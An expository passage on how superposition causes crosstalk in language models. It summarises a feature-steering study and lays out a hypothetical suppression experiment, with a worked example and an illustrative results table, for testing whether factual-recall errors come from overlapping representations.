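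Gong and colleagues found that the shift was larger when the overlap was greater, even after they controlled for remaining similarity in meaning. They also compared it with the effect of pushing along random features. In their example, they push along a "Beethoven" feature while the model completes a sentence about a brother trying a new recipe. This is causal evidence that superposition produces crosstalk in trained language models, but the experiment did not involve recalling facts, and it added an interfering signal instead of removing one. Amplifying neurons that took part in more than 500 features changed the output strongly, while switching them off had much less effect.

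Some interference patterns transferred to models with up to 70 billion parameters, which weakens the earlier suggestion that errors from chance overlaps should differ between models. But Gong and colleagues selected patterns that two small models shared, so their results don't show how much interference is shared overall. The transfer experiments also used a different steering method, whose effects were about ten times as large in the small models but hardly depended on the amount of overlap.

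### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the full suppression test on natural facts. The test would use questions that the model answers wrongly and for which the researcher had predicted the likely competing answers in advance. Some questions would ask about facts that the model can complete in their original passages, with controls for whether it could infer them from the context. Others would ask about similar facts from after the model's training.

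Suppressing the competitor can also weaken the correct answer, because the two chemists' keys overlap. If the researcher deletes the whole direction of the competitor's key from the chemist's lookup, Antwerp's signal disappears, but with an overlap of 0.6, Ghent's also falls, from 0.4 to 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.26. That is barely above the highest score expected from random variation among the other cities in the earlier example. Subtracting only the competitor's contribution to the answer would leave Ghent's signal intact.

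Suppose that the experiment covers 100 errors of each kind and produces these numbers of correct answers:

| Correct answer | Competitor suppressed | Random entity suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 45 | 8 |
| Not stored | 6 | 5 |

Of 100 errors on facts the model has stored, suppressing the competitor corrects 37 more than random suppression does, but it corrects only one more when the model hasn't stored the answer. Crosstalk from the predicted competitors would then account for about 36 of the 100 errors on stored facts. The other 64 could involve weaker traces, several competitors at once, cue mismatch or a guessing habit that the suppression left in place.
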